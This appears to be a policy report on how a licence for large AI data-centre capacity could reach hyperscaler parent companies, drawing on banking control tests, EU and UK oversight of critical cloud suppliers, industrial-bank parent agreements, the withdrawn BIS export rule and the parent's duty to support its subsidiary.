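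Banking regulators are better placed because they publish lists of holding companies through the National Information Center, which the Congressional Research Service used to count large banking groups.

### Five questions to ask about a site

A regulator could work out who does what at any data centre by asking five questions and checking each answer against a document.

1. **Who owns the site?** The deed names the owner of the land, and the lease names the company entitled to use the buildings. The balance sheet is a poor substitute. Microsoft's property and equipment include $82.7 billion, before depreciation, of assets held under finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases even though the landlord usually keeps legal title.
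2. **Who owns the chips?** Purchase invoices and the owner's asset register should settle this. The regulator also needs to know about any lender with a claim on the chips, because the lender could seize and move them if the borrower defaults.
3. **Who runs the software that allocates capacity?** This program, often called a scheduler, assigns computing jobs to machines. The regulator should ask which company's staff have administrator accounts, because they can see each customer's usage and stop a job.
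4. **Who employs the staff?** Payroll records and contractors' agreements show who can enter the building, replace a machine or turn off the power. Building engineers and software operators often have different employers.
5. **Who decides what runs?** A customer may have reserved the whole site for years and chosen every job itself. Inside a hyperscaler the decision may belong to a planning committee or the chief executive, and the regulator would find it in budget papers and minutes.

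Different companies can own and run the same data centre, as at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built the campus and formed a joint venture in 2024 with the investors Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure to finance it. Oracle rents the buildings. The ownership may have changed since, so a regulator would check the deeds. The site is part of Stargate, a group of AI data-centre projects that Oracle is building with OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Oracle had delivered 42% of the capacity at Abilene and planned to deliver another 35% within three months.

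Who owns the chips depends on the contract. Oracle said in a 2026 press release that for most of the equipment in its large AI contracts, either the customer pays in advance and Oracle buys the chips, or the customer buys the chips and supplies them to Oracle. In the second case the customer would presumably still own the chips and could ask for them back, so ordering Oracle to keep them idle might lead to a dispute with the customer. Oracle sells the capacity as a cloud service, so its software probably allocates the machines, but OpenAI, as the customer, chooses which models to train on them. The building staff may work for a landlord or contractor. One campus could therefore involve five companies: a joint venture, a chip buyer, a cloud operator, a facilities contractor and an AI developer.

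The best candidate for the licence is the company that runs the allocation software, because it can see who is using the chips and cut off their access. It would still need help from the other companies that own and run the data centre, so the regulator could require an applicant to show contracts that give it access to the building, records of every chip on the site and authority over the staff in an emergency.

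A design that licenses only subsidiaries would be hard to apply to Microsoft if Microsoft Corporation itself runs Azure, because the licensee would be the parent, which also sells Windows. The government would first have to make Microsoft move its data-centre business into a subsidiary. Amazon would probably have to merge or link existing companies, while Alphabet would have to split Google LLC or accept a licence on most of its business.

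### The banking test of control

Once the regulator has a list of companies, it has to decide which belong to the same group. Banking law does this with a test of control. According to the Congressional Research Service, one purpose of the test is to prevent a company from controlling several banks without registering as a bank holding company.

Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls another if it meets any one of three conditions:

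- It owns, controls or can vote 25% or more of any class of the other company's voting shares.
- It controls the election of a majority of the other company's directors.
- The Fed finds, after giving it notice and the chance of a hearing, that it has a controlling influence over the other company's management or policies.

The 25% condition has no exception for a passive investor. A company with 25% of the votes has control even if someone else holds the other 75%, so a business can have two or more controlling parents. Shares without votes, such as the 5.4 billion Class C shares recorded in Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), do not count towards the 25%.

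The Act also applies to companies, not individuals. Although Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, owns well over 25% of its shares, an equivalent rule for compute would cover Oracle Corporation but not him.

Controlling influence used to be hard to apply because investors had to piece together its meaning from the Fed's past decisions and private advice. In 2020 the Fed adopted a rule that sets out when it will presume control. The more votes an investor has, the less business it can do with the company before the Fed presumes control.

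| Investor's share of a class of voting stock | Business with the investor, as a share of the company's annual revenue or expenses, that triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| 5% to just under 10% | 10% or more |
| 10% to just under 15% | 5% or more |
| 15% to just under 25% | 2% or more |

An investor with at least 5% of the votes is also presumed to control a company if it fills a quarter of the board. So is an investor that holds a third of the company's total equity or includes the company in its own consolidated accounts. A company that runs another's business under a management contract can be presumed to control it without owning any shares. The investor can dispute a presumption by showing that it does not control the company.

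### Leases, joint ventures and financing companies

A lease does not normally give a tenant control of its landlord. Under the banking test, Oracle could rent every building at Abilene and still not control the joint venture that owns them, unless it also had shares, board seats or a management contract. The regulator should therefore count a data centre's capacity towards the company that operates it, whoever owns the building. Otherwise a hyperscaler could reduce its counted capacity by selling its data centres and renting them back.

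Leasing is common enough that licensing rules should account for it. In June 2026 Microsoft had about $88.5 billion of lease liabilities on its balance sheet. It had also signed another $329.1 billion of leases, mostly for data centres, that had not yet started, and some of these depend on conditions in the contracts. They will begin between its 2027 and 2033 financial years and last up to 20 years. A regulator relying on the balance sheet would miss most of this future capacity, so it would do better to ask for signed leases.

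If two companies each hold half the votes in a data-centre joint venture, both control it, and its capacity counts towards both groups' totals. If five companies each hold 20%, none reaches the 25% threshold, so the regulator has to look at the business each does with the venture. A member that rents half of the venture's space would exceed the 2% limit on such business and so would be presumed to control it.

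Hyperscalers can also pay for campuses through a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one project and borrow against it. If outside investors held 80% of the votes and the hyperscaler 20%, the hyperscaler would not control the company under the 25% condition alone. But if the hyperscaler's rent were the company's only income, the 2020 rule would presume control. The banking test works well here because a company with only one tenant is unlikely to defy that tenant.

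The test works less well when a hyperscaler supports a project without buying shares. In 2025 Alphabet gave guarantees and other credit support to some of its infrastructure suppliers. A guarantor can demand a say in how a project spends its money, but the 2020 rule's limits on business relationships apply only to investors with at least 5% of the votes. A compute licence could close this gap by treating a guarantee of most of a project's debt, or a right to decide how most of its capacity is used, as evidence of control.

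In another respect, the banking test would be too broad. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, shares in its revenue, holds rights to its models and sells it computing power. If Microsoft held even 5% of a class of OpenAI's voting shares, OpenAI's purchases would probably exceed the 10% limit, and the regulator would presume that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Yet AI developers commonly buy a lot of computing power from their investors, and the two companies may still compete and keep secrets from each other. A presumption of control would make Microsoft responsible for training runs that it might have no right to inspect. A compute licence could keep the 25% condition for AI developers but, below that level, ignore purchases of cloud services on ordinary commercial terms.

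### A one-gigawatt campus

Suppose a compute licence applies to any company that operates at least 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and a hyperscaler helps to develop a 1,000-megawatt campus that four companies share. Both the threshold and the campus are illustrative.

| Company | What it does | Capacity it operates | Link to the hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Owns the land and buildings | 0 MW | Hyperscaler has 20% of the votes and pays 75% of the rent |
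| Laboratory company | Leases space and runs machines for the group's own AI research | 400 MW | Wholly owned |
| Cloud operator | Runs machines for outside customers | 350 MW | Wholly owned |
| AI developer | Rents space and runs its own chips | 250 MW | Hyperscaler has 12% of the votes and supplies services worth 30% of its expenses |

If the law counts each company separately, none reaches 500 megawatts, so none needs a licence. If the law counted owned capacity instead, the landlord would be the only licensee, although it has no customer records and cannot stop a training run.

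Counted as a group, however, the laboratory company and the cloud operator run 750 megawatts, so the group needs a licence. The banking presumptions would add the AI developer, because the hyperscaler holds more than 10% of its votes and accounts for more than 5% of its expenses, raising the total to 1,000 megawatts. But the group passes the threshold without the developer, so the regulator could require a licence without establishing that the hyperscaler controls it. The hyperscaler is also presumed to control the landlord. Including the landlord adds no megawatts, since the others already operate the machines in its buildings, but it would help the regulator obtain the leases and enter the site.

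The group could also split the same 750 megawatts among five campuses of 150 megawatts, each run by a different subsidiary. Senator Warner's data-centre bill would cover each campus, because it applies to any facility of 25 megawatts or more whoever owns it, but it would also cover many sites unconnected to large AI projects. The BIS export rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so it would cover the five campuses only if the group connected them. A group-wide threshold would cover them either way. One proposal for AI developers bases its threshold on spending instead of computing capacity.

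The regulator would have to decide when a megawatt counts toward the threshold. If the hyperscaler's one-gigawatt campus opened at the pace reported for Abilene, it would go from 420 to 770 megawatts in about three months, and the group could pass the threshold before the regulator had reviewed its application. The law could avoid this by counting capacity that the group has contracted to build or lease. The group would then apply while the site was still under construction, and the regulator could ask for changes to the leases and the allocation software before customers depended on them.

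The cloud operator may not know how many megawatts the laboratory company runs, and it has no power to make a sister company tell it, but the parent can find out. Even a design that licenses only subsidiaries would therefore need to put one duty on the parent, to file a yearly list of the companies it controls, the sites they use and the capacity each one operates.

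## Four existing ways to draw the line between subsidiary and parent

A yearly list of companies, sites and megawatts would show a regulator what a hyperscaler's group contains, but would require nothing else of the parent. Lawmakers have already had to decide how much more to require of a company that owns a regulated business but earns most of its money elsewhere. The European Union and the United Kingdom oversee cloud companies that serve banks. American law lets commercial companies own one kind of insured bank, and has a separate provision for separating a commercial group's financial businesses from the rest. In January 2025 the US government offered data-centre operators an export authorisation that limited where the whole group could put its chips.

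### Restriction, segregation and inclusion

Financial regulators ran into the same problem when technology companies began to offer payments and loans. The Financial Stability Institute, the research and training arm of the Bank for International Settlements, studied it in *Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues, 2022). The paper points out that most financial rules bind only the company that holds a licence, not the rest of its group. It argues that much of the danger comes from what the companies in a group share, such as customer data and computer systems.

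They compared two remedies. Segregation would require the group to separate its financial services from its other businesses, and would limit what the two sides could share. Inclusion would put requirements on the whole group, including the parent. They thought segregation was simpler and bolder, but inclusion was better suited to the particular risks. Agustín Carstens, then the Bank's general manager, added a third option, restriction, which would ban large technology companies from regulated financial activities. He also noted that regulators could combine segregation with inclusion (Carstens 2023, in *Big techs in finance*).

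For data centres, restriction would mean forcing Amazon to sell its cloud business or Alphabet to stop running large AI sites, which goes well beyond licensing. Segregation matches the ring-fence in the subsidiary-plus-parent-duties design. Inclusion is close to the whole-group design but lighter than the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. The group's rules would mostly cover governance, conduct and resilience to breakdowns, and financial soundness only where appropriate. This suits a hyperscaler better, because its shared login service is a bigger concern than its debts.

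Segregation would be harder for a hyperscaler than for the companies the Institute had in mind. A technology company can usually move its payments business into a separate subsidiary without much effect on its online shop. Alphabet's businesses share their data centres, so a separate data-centre company would have to supply nearly everything else in the group.

The existing arrangements mix these approaches in different amounts.

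| Arrangement | Company the government binds | What the parent must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU oversight of critical technology suppliers | The designated supplier | Little, unless the authorities designate the parent itself | In force, with a first list of 19 suppliers |
| UK oversight of critical third parties | The designated supplier | Answer some requests for information | In force, with nine suppliers |
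| Industrial bank with a commercial parent | The bank, and the parent by written agreement | Accept examination, file reports and support the bank | In force and in use |
| Intermediate holding company | A new subsidiary that holds the financial businesses | Support the new company and report on its ability to do so | In force, but never used on a commercial parent |
| Export authorisation for data-centre operators | The operator, with limits that count the whole group | Keep the group's chips within geographical limits | Withdrawn |

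### Cloud subsidiaries that serve banks

Many banks, insurers and stock exchanges run their systems on rented cloud computers, so a fault at one provider can stop several at once. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services worldwide, including those of British banks such as Lloyds. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as background to the British rules. British banks normally contract with one of Amazon's European subsidiaries, but this fault began in America.

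The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly designate the technology suppliers most critical to the financial system. They started from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025), a notice from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV. They then assessed how important each supplier was and how easily its customers could replace it, and suppliers could object before the final decision.

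The authorities published the first list of 19 companies on 18 November 2025. The UK Treasury's first designations, of four companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. Both lists include a company from each of the four hyperscalers.

| Group | Company the EU named | Company the UK named |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl | Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL |
| Alphabet | Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Google Cloud EMEA Limited |
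| Microsoft | Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited |
| Oracle | Oracle Nederland B.V. | Oracle Corporation UK Limited |

Huertas and Schmidt's *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* gives the other 15 companies on the EU list as Accenture plc, Bloomberg L.P., Capgemini SE, Colt Technology Services, Deutsche Telekom AG, Equinix (EMEA) B.V., Fidelity National Information Services, Inc., IBM's parent company, InterXion HeadQuarters B.V., Kyndryl Inc., LSEG Data and Risk Limited, NTT DATA Inc., Orange SA, SAP SE and Tata Consultancy Services Limited. The authorities designated the parent companies of the Accenture, IBM and SAP groups, so DORA allows them to designate a parent, but for the hyperscalers they chose European subsidiaries.

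The EU judges a supplier's importance across its whole group. Article 31 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's unofficial copy, *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), requires the authorities to consider the services "provided by the group as a whole" when a supplier belongs to a group. Suppose an Irish company serves 200 banks and its German sister company serves another 150. The authorities assess the services to all 350, so the group cannot avoid being designated critical by dividing its customers among subsidiaries. A compute licence could likewise apply its capacity threshold to the whole group.

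The group's duties are much narrower than the test. A group with a designated supplier must name one legal company to deal with the authorities. Financial firms can keep using a designated supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. For the first list, that deadline fell in about November 2026. The supplier must also report changes in the subsidiary's management. These rules give inspectors an office to visit and someone to question in Europe, but the engineers who run the group's central systems may still work in Seattle.

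Under DORA, one of the three authorities leads oversight of each supplier. It can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier with turnover of €36.5 billion a year would face at most €1 million a day. A supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain its reasons but does not face the penalty. National regulators can then require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

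Inspection powers are weaker still outside the EU, where the lead authority can visit premises only if the supplier consents and the local authorities, once notified, do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, January 2026) reported doubts among risk managers about how much control the regulators would have over cloud providers, even with some EU subsidiaries on the list. The doubts seem justified, because if a login system that Microsoft Corporation runs in Washington state puts a bank's data at risk, Microsoft's Irish subsidiary can pass on a recommendation but cannot order its parent to follow it.

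DORA's exemption for companies that supply technology only within their own group would defeat a compute licence that copied it. Article 31 does not let the authorities designate these companies because financial regulators already monitor risks across their groups, but no regulator does this for AI. If a licence exempted data centres that serve only their own group, Alphabet could train Gemini in an exempt company, and the regulator would not see the training runs it had most reason to ask about.

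Britain reaches a similar result by a different route. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party", usually on the recommendation of the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators. The Treasury can also designate a company without a recommendation or remove a designation, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's guide *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The regulators then oversee the company jointly.

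The Treasury designates one company at a time. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury told a committee of MPs in a letter that a supplier consists of many legal companies and that it had looked for "the most relevant entity". Unlike the EU, Britain does not require the supplier to set up a local subsidiary. Amazon's designated company is in Luxembourg, Microsoft's and Google's are in Ireland, and only Oracle's is British.

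The regulators can demand information from the designated company and from "persons connected with" it. In the equivalent power over banks and other authorised firms, connected persons include other companies in the group and the firm's controllers. If the term means the same here, the regulators could write to Amazon.com, Inc. in Seattle about the systems behind its European cloud services, though enforcing the request against an American company with no British business of its own would be harder. The regulators can also require an independent review, known as a section 166 report, of the kind financial firms already face, as Claims Journal (2024) explained before the rules took effect.

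Oversight nevertheless covers only systemic services supplied to the financial sector, "not firms' wider operations", according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). The regulators can ask how Amazon would keep a bank's payment system running, but they have no general authority to ask what Amazon's researchers are training. Designation also differs from a licence because it does not amount to authorisation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The four companies had served British banks for years before they were designated. A regulator that relies on designation cannot refuse a company entry, so it has no chance to set conditions when the company has most reason to accept them.

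Keir Starmer's government made the July designations, and its successor has kept the system. On 17 November 2026 the Treasury added Bloomberg L.P., Form3 UK Limited, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc., Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited and Bottomline Technologies Limited, bringing the total to nine, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). The Treasury still expects the number to stay small and limits oversight to particular services. For example, it designated BlackRock, an American investment manager, for Aladdin, the software that BlackRock rents to other investors, as Reuters reported in *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg*. The designation does not put BlackRock's own funds under the British regulators' supervision.

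These systems are too new to judge by results. The EU authorities will have completed only two full years of oversight by the end of 2027, and the European Commission will ask for their advice on the designation criteria that year, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*. British regulators also have narrower sanctions over suppliers than over banks. They can publicly censure a supplier and restrict its services to financial firms, but the Act does not let them fine it. Meg Hillier, who chairs the MPs' Treasury committee, has suggested that the government may one day need to designate AI companies too. Even then, the regulators would oversee those companies as suppliers to financial firms and would not oversee their internal research.

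### Industrial banks with commercial parents

American law makes one large exception to the separation of banking from commerce, for industrial banks. These are state-chartered banks, usually in Utah, that can take insured deposits. When Congress widened the definition of a bank in 1987, it exempted them on certain conditions, mainly that those with more than $100 million in assets generally cannot offer ordinary checking accounts. The owner of an exempt bank does not become a bank holding company, so Amazon could apply to own one without giving up its shops or coming under Federal Reserve supervision.

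The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the state regulator examine the bank. For a long time the FDIC negotiated conditions with each parent separately. In December 2020 it adopted a standard set, Part 354 of its regulations (12 CFR Part 354), which applies to parents that acquired or opened an industrial bank on or after 1 April 2021 and are not under the Fed's consolidated supervision. Before the bank can join the group, the parent must sign a written agreement with both the FDIC and the bank. In it, the parent agrees to:

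- give the FDIC a list of all its subsidiaries and update it every year;
- let the FDIC examine the parent and each subsidiary to check that they are keeping the agreement and the relevant laws;
- report every year on the group's operations, and on request on its finances, risk controls, data security and dealings with the bank;
- keep the records that the FDIC needs to assess risks to the bank;
- arrange an independent audit of the bank every year;
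- fill less than half of the seats on the bank's board;
- keep the bank's capital and liquidity at the levels the FDIC sets, which is a support duty;
- sign a tax agreement that protects the bank's claim to its own tax refunds.

The FDIC can ask for more, including a plan for selling or closing the bank without a government takeover. The bank also needs the FDIC's approval for decisions such as a material change of business plan or a contract that hands important work to its parent. If one person controls the parent, the FDIC can refuse to go ahead unless that person signs too. A compute licence with the same clause could bind Larry Ellison as well as Oracle, which the Bank Holding Company Act's definition of control could not do.

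This is probably the most useful of the existing models for the hyperscalers, because it was written for parents that make cars or sell software. It lets the regulator impose obligations on the parent without supervising every business the parent owns. The agreement could oblige Amazon.com, Inc. to record every use its own AI researchers make of the data-centre arm's chips and to let inspectors check those records.

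But the FDIC's right to examine is narrower than the Fed's. Its examiners visit a carmaker to see whether it is keeping its promises and obeying the law, and the agency does not rate the parent or set its capital requirements. A Fed examiner who finds an unforeseen danger in the parent can raise it, whereas an inspector under a Part 354 agreement has to connect it to a promise, a law or a risk to the bank. If an agreement with Amazon covered the group's training runs but not its software-update system, an inspector who found that the update system could reach the model weights might have no clause to rely on.

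In 2016 the Fed recommended that Congress abolish the exemption, partly because it lets companies own insured banks without consolidated supervision or the limits on commerce that other bank owners face. Banks and their trade associations have made the same complaint, though they also have a commercial interest in keeping large retailers and technology companies out. They also worry that a commercial parent could press its bank to lend to the parent's customers and refuse loans to the parent's rivals. When Walmart applied for an industrial bank in 2005, the opposition was so strong that the FDIC suspended decisions on such applications, and Walmart withdrew in 2007.

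Supporters reply that federal law already restricts dealings between any insured bank and its affiliates, and that few industrial banks have failed. Two failed after the 2008 crisis. The larger, Advanta Bank Corp. in Utah, had about $1.6 billion in assets and closed in March 2010, four months after its parent filed for bankruptcy. But the number of failures makes the record look better than it was, because it leaves out companies that the government rescued. GMAC, the car-finance company that General Motors partly owned, also had an industrial bank. In December 2008 it became a bank holding company to get government support, which put it under the supervision that the exemption had let it avoid. It eventually received $17.2 billion, and the Fed made General Motors cut its stake to less than 10%.

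Part 354 has existed only since 2021, and no parent has yet had to rescue a bank under it in a general financial crisis. How the FDIC applies it already depends heavily on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FDIC proposed to be more suspicious of banks that mainly finance their parents' products. In 2025, under new leadership, it asked for new public comment on its approach to industrial banks, and in January 2026 it approved deposit insurance for Ford Credit Bank and GM Financial Bank. Supporters can reasonably answer that both carmakers had to sign the standard commitments, but a regulator that negotiates agreements can also accept weaker ones. A compute law should therefore fix the minimum terms and require the signed agreements to be published.

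Timing would also be a problem. Ford could not get what it wanted without the FDIC's consent, but Microsoft already runs its data centres, and a regulator could hardly order Azure switched off until Microsoft signed the agreement. The government would need a transition period, perhaps with a ban on adding capacity after a fixed date unless Microsoft had signed.

### The intermediate holding company

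Congress considered commercial parents again in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, and allowed it to place a financial company that is not a bank under the Fed's supervision. To do so, the Council must find that the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, and two-thirds of its voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree.

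Because some of these companies might also own businesses outside finance, Section 167 of the Act lets the Fed order a designated company to move its financial activities into an intermediate holding company, a new company placed between the parent and the financial subsidiaries. The Fed must do so when necessary to supervise the financial activities properly or to keep its supervision from spreading to the commercial ones. The designated company would have 90 days to comply, unless the Fed allowed longer.

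Suppose a group earned 90% of its revenue from lending and insurance and 10% from hotels. The Fed would supervise the new holding company and everything below it, while the parent and the hotels would stay outside. The parent would still have to act as a source of strength for the new company. The Fed could require sworn reports from the parent and its executives, but only to check that the parent could provide that support and was complying with the section. The Fed could also write rules on dealings between the new company and the hotels, and enforce the section against the parent as though it were a bank holding company.

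Hyperscalers fall outside this system because the Council can designate only a company "predominantly engaged in financial activities". At least 85% of the company's consolidated revenue or assets must be related to finance. Google Cloud brings in less than 15% of Alphabet's revenue, so Alphabet would fail the revenue test even if every cloud customer were a bank and the law counted all their payments as financial.

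Designating only the data-centre arm would not solve this. The Fed counts processing financial data for others as a financial activity, and a company that does it can process some other data as well, but non-financial data can supply no more than 49% of its data-processing revenue. A cloud company with mostly non-financial customers fails that test too. In 2019, after a breach of customer data that the bank Capital One stored with Amazon, two Democratic members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked the Council to designate the leading cloud companies as financial market utilities, a category for systems that clear and settle payments or securities. The 85% test does not apply to that category, but renting out computers is quite different from settling payments, and the Council did not make the designation.

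The Council's record is discouraging. It designated four companies: the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential in September 2013, and another insurer, MetLife, in December 2014. MetLife sued and won in 2016, when a federal judge held that the Council should have assessed how likely MetLife was to get into distress and considered the cost of designation. The Council later released the other three and has had no company under designation since October 2018.

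GE Capital is the closest precedent for a data-centre arm, because its parent, General Electric, was mainly a manufacturer. The Council designated only the lending subsidiary, so General Electric did not need an intermediate holding company. In 2015 the Fed ordered GE Capital to meet standards similar to those for large banking groups. It added requirements that some directors be independent of General Electric and rules on dealings between the two companies. By then General Electric had announced that it would sell most of the business. The Council removed the designation in June 2016, after GE Capital had become much smaller and less connected to the rest of the financial system. Designation appears to have helped reduce the risk, though General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave lending. The Fed had little time to find out how well its limits worked.

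Whether the Council uses its power depends on its policy. In 2019 it adopted guidance that made designating single companies a last resort, after regulators had tried to deal with risky activities across a whole industry. It dropped that approach in 2023, but guidance it proposed in 2026 would move back towards it and make new designations less likely. Changing the guidance could not bring in Amazon or Microsoft, because the 85% test is in the statute.

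Congress could copy section 167 for compute, replacing the revenue test with a capacity threshold, but it would have to decide which activities belong in the new company. If only the data centres moved, the AI researchers who used them would stay with the parent, and the regulator would again be asking the data-centre arm about decisions made elsewhere. If the AI laboratory moved too, one supervised company would both request the ten thousand chips and supply them. Section 167 lets a company keep its internal treasury and investment work outside the new structure. A similar exception for a hyperscaler's "internal computing" would let the group keep its largest training runs outside the supervised company.

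### An export authorisation that counted the whole group

The last arrangement limited the group as a whole without supervising its other businesses. In January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration, the export agency BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into tiers for exports of advanced chips. The United States and 18 allies had the easiest access, and countries under American arms embargoes had almost none. Most others had national quotas, with a basic allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance per country over three years, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

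Large cloud companies could avoid the quotas with an authorisation called Universal Validated End User status. An operator qualified only if it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies. It could then send chips to its data centres in most countries without a separate licence for each shipment. In return it had to meet security and reporting requirements and keep within three limits on its AI computing power, which the rule added up across the operator's corporate group:

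- no more than 25% could be outside the United States and the 18 allies;
- no more than 7% could be in any one country outside them;
- an operator with its headquarters in the United States had to keep at least 50% at home.

An American hyperscaler with a million chips of equal speed could put up to 250,000 of them outside the allied countries, including at most 70,000 in Malaysia, and had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. To put 80,000 in Malaysia, it would have needed about 1,143,000 chips worldwide.

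The 7% limit made sense only for the whole group, because a subsidiary that ran only Malaysian data centres would have all its chips in Malaysia. The operator therefore had to get figures from its parent and sister companies, whether or not they had any part in the export. The group did not have to open its advertising or retail business to inspectors. The rule covered the operator's parent and sister companies only through this one calculation.

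The rule concerned where the chips were and how well the operator guarded them. It put no general duty on the parent to disclose which models it was training in Virginia, and it did not address whether the group had enough money to keep its sites secure.

Nobody found out whether the limits worked, because the rule was dropped before companies had to comply with most of it. The hyperscalers attacked it early, and Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted that it would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance deadline, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with countries in the lower tier. It was objecting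 more to the quotas and the ranking of countries than to counting a group's chips together, and it still looks to the ultimate parent in the ownership test of the November 2026 rule.

A compute licence could use the same count to find out what the group does with its own machines. Suppose the parent must certify that the group controls a million chips, and the data-centre arm's records show 600,000 rented to outside customers and 300,000 assigned to named internal projects. The inspector can ask about the other 100,000. Some will be broken, idle or waiting for installation, but the arm would have to show which. A large undeclared training run would be much harder to hide among them. As with buildings, the count would have to include chips that the group rents.

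## The parent's duty to support its subsidiary

Counting a group's chips would not make the parent fund its data-centre arm. Banking law tries to secure such funding through the source-of-strength duty, which calls on a holding company to support its subsidiary banks. Regulators have relied on this duty for decades, but no court has settled how much a parent must pay. Other laws and contracts secure firmer commitments, so they are better models for a compute licence.

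### From an approval test to a statute

Levitin (2024), in *Samson's Toupée*, traces the duty to the Banking Act of 1933. A company needed a permit to vote its shares in a bank, and had to meet a financial test to get one. Many companies did not vote, and in 1954 only 18 of 114 known holding companies had permits. Congress was worried about owners looting their banks, and the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 covered owners whether or not they voted, but did not require them to rescue their banks.

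The Federal Reserve developed the idea of support from its power to approve new holding companies. In a 1966 order it reasoned that it had to consider whether an applicant could help its banks when they needed money, although the Bank Holding Company Act did not use those words. In the 1970s it rejected several applicants that planned to repay their own debts out of the bank's dividends. In *Board of Governors v. First Lincolnwood Corp.* (1978) the Supreme Court upheld the Fed's power to refuse an applicant with weak finances, even if the transaction would not weaken those finances further. The Court did not decide whether a company that already had approval must later send its bank money.

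In 1984 the Fed added a continuing duty of support to Regulation Y, its rules for bank holding companies, requiring that a company "shall serve as a source of financial and managerial strength to its subsidiary banks". The Fed presented this as existing policy, but checking a company's finances when it applies is very different from obliging it to pay for a rescue ten years later.

The Fed first tried to enforce the duty in February 1987, when it ordered Hawkeye Bancorp to put capital into a failing farm bank. Hawkeye refused, the state closed the bank and the Fed withdrew the order. The Federal Reserve's *Unsound Banking Practices* (1987), published that April, set out the policy. A parent that could help a failing bank and did not would generally be committing an unsafe practice, breaking Regulation Y or both, and could usually expect a cease-and-desist order. The Fed allowed for exceptions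 in unusual cases. It justified the duty on the grounds that the parent profits from the bank's public backing and so owes something in return. A compute licence gives a hyperscaler no such backing, so the case for a support duty would have to rest on the harm that an abandoned or badly guarded data centre could do to other people.

In 1988 the Fed pressed MCorp, a Texas holding company, to use $400 million of non-bank assets to help its 20 failing banks. When this failed, the Fed began proceedings to make MCorp recapitalise them. MCorp went bankrupt and asked the courts to stop the Fed. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that the Fed had no authority to impose the duty of support. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1991 because courts could not interrupt the Fed's proceedings, but it did not rule on the duty itself. The Fed ended its order in 1992, after MCorp had put more capital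 into its remaining banks. Even a legally doubtful order could therefore bring in some money, though it took about four years.

Congress wrote the duty into law in the Dodd-Frank Act. The U.S. Code (2010) requires the federal bank regulators to make holding companies serve as a source of financial strength. It extends the duty to any other company that controls an insured bank, including the commercial parents of industrial banks, and lets regulators demand sworn reports from those companies. But it defines financial strength as the "ability" to provide help if the bank is in distress. On a literal reading, a parent with $5 billion in cash meets the definition even if it refuses to send the bank any. The statute also sets no amount, deadline or trigger for payment.

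The regulators were supposed to settle such points in joint rules by July 2012. American Banker's *Bank Parents About to Receive a Big Wake Up Call* reported that they were working on a proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service, they had issued no rules by December 2024, and they do not appear to have issued any since. PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1831o–1* shows that the instruction to write them was still in the law in April 2026.

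The Congressional Research Service nevertheless thinks the statute made the duty easier to enforce, citing the Fed's 2023 order against Silvergate's parent. Levitin thinks the statute changed little, because a parent that has signed no contract still does not owe a failed bank's debts. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its parent sued to recover about $2 billion it had on deposit there, and the FDIC did not raise the source-of-strength duty in response. Levitin discloses that he advised an investor in the parent's debt, who would gain if the duty were weak. The two cases are compatible because Silvergate's parent agreed to the order while its bank was still open and repaying depositors, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's parent was bankrupt and its bank had already failed.

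### Guarantees, sister banks and pledged assets

A 1991 law requires the clearest financial commitment from a parent. A bank that falls below any of its required capital levels must give its regulator a plan for restoring them, generally within 45 days. The regulator cannot accept the plan unless every company that controls the bank guarantees that the bank will carry it out. The guarantee lasts until the bank has had adequate capital, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

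The law caps what all the controlling companies together can owe at the lesser of two amounts:

- 5% of the bank's total assets when it became undercapitalised;
- the sum needed to bring it up to every capital standard when it fails to carry out the plan.

Suppose a bank has $20 billion of assets when it becomes undercapitalised. The parent's liability is capped at 5 per cent of that, or $1 billion. If the bank later fails to carry out its plan and needs $600 million, the parent owes the full $600 million. If the bank needs $1.4 billion, the parent owes only $1 billion, and the remaining $400 million must come from another source.

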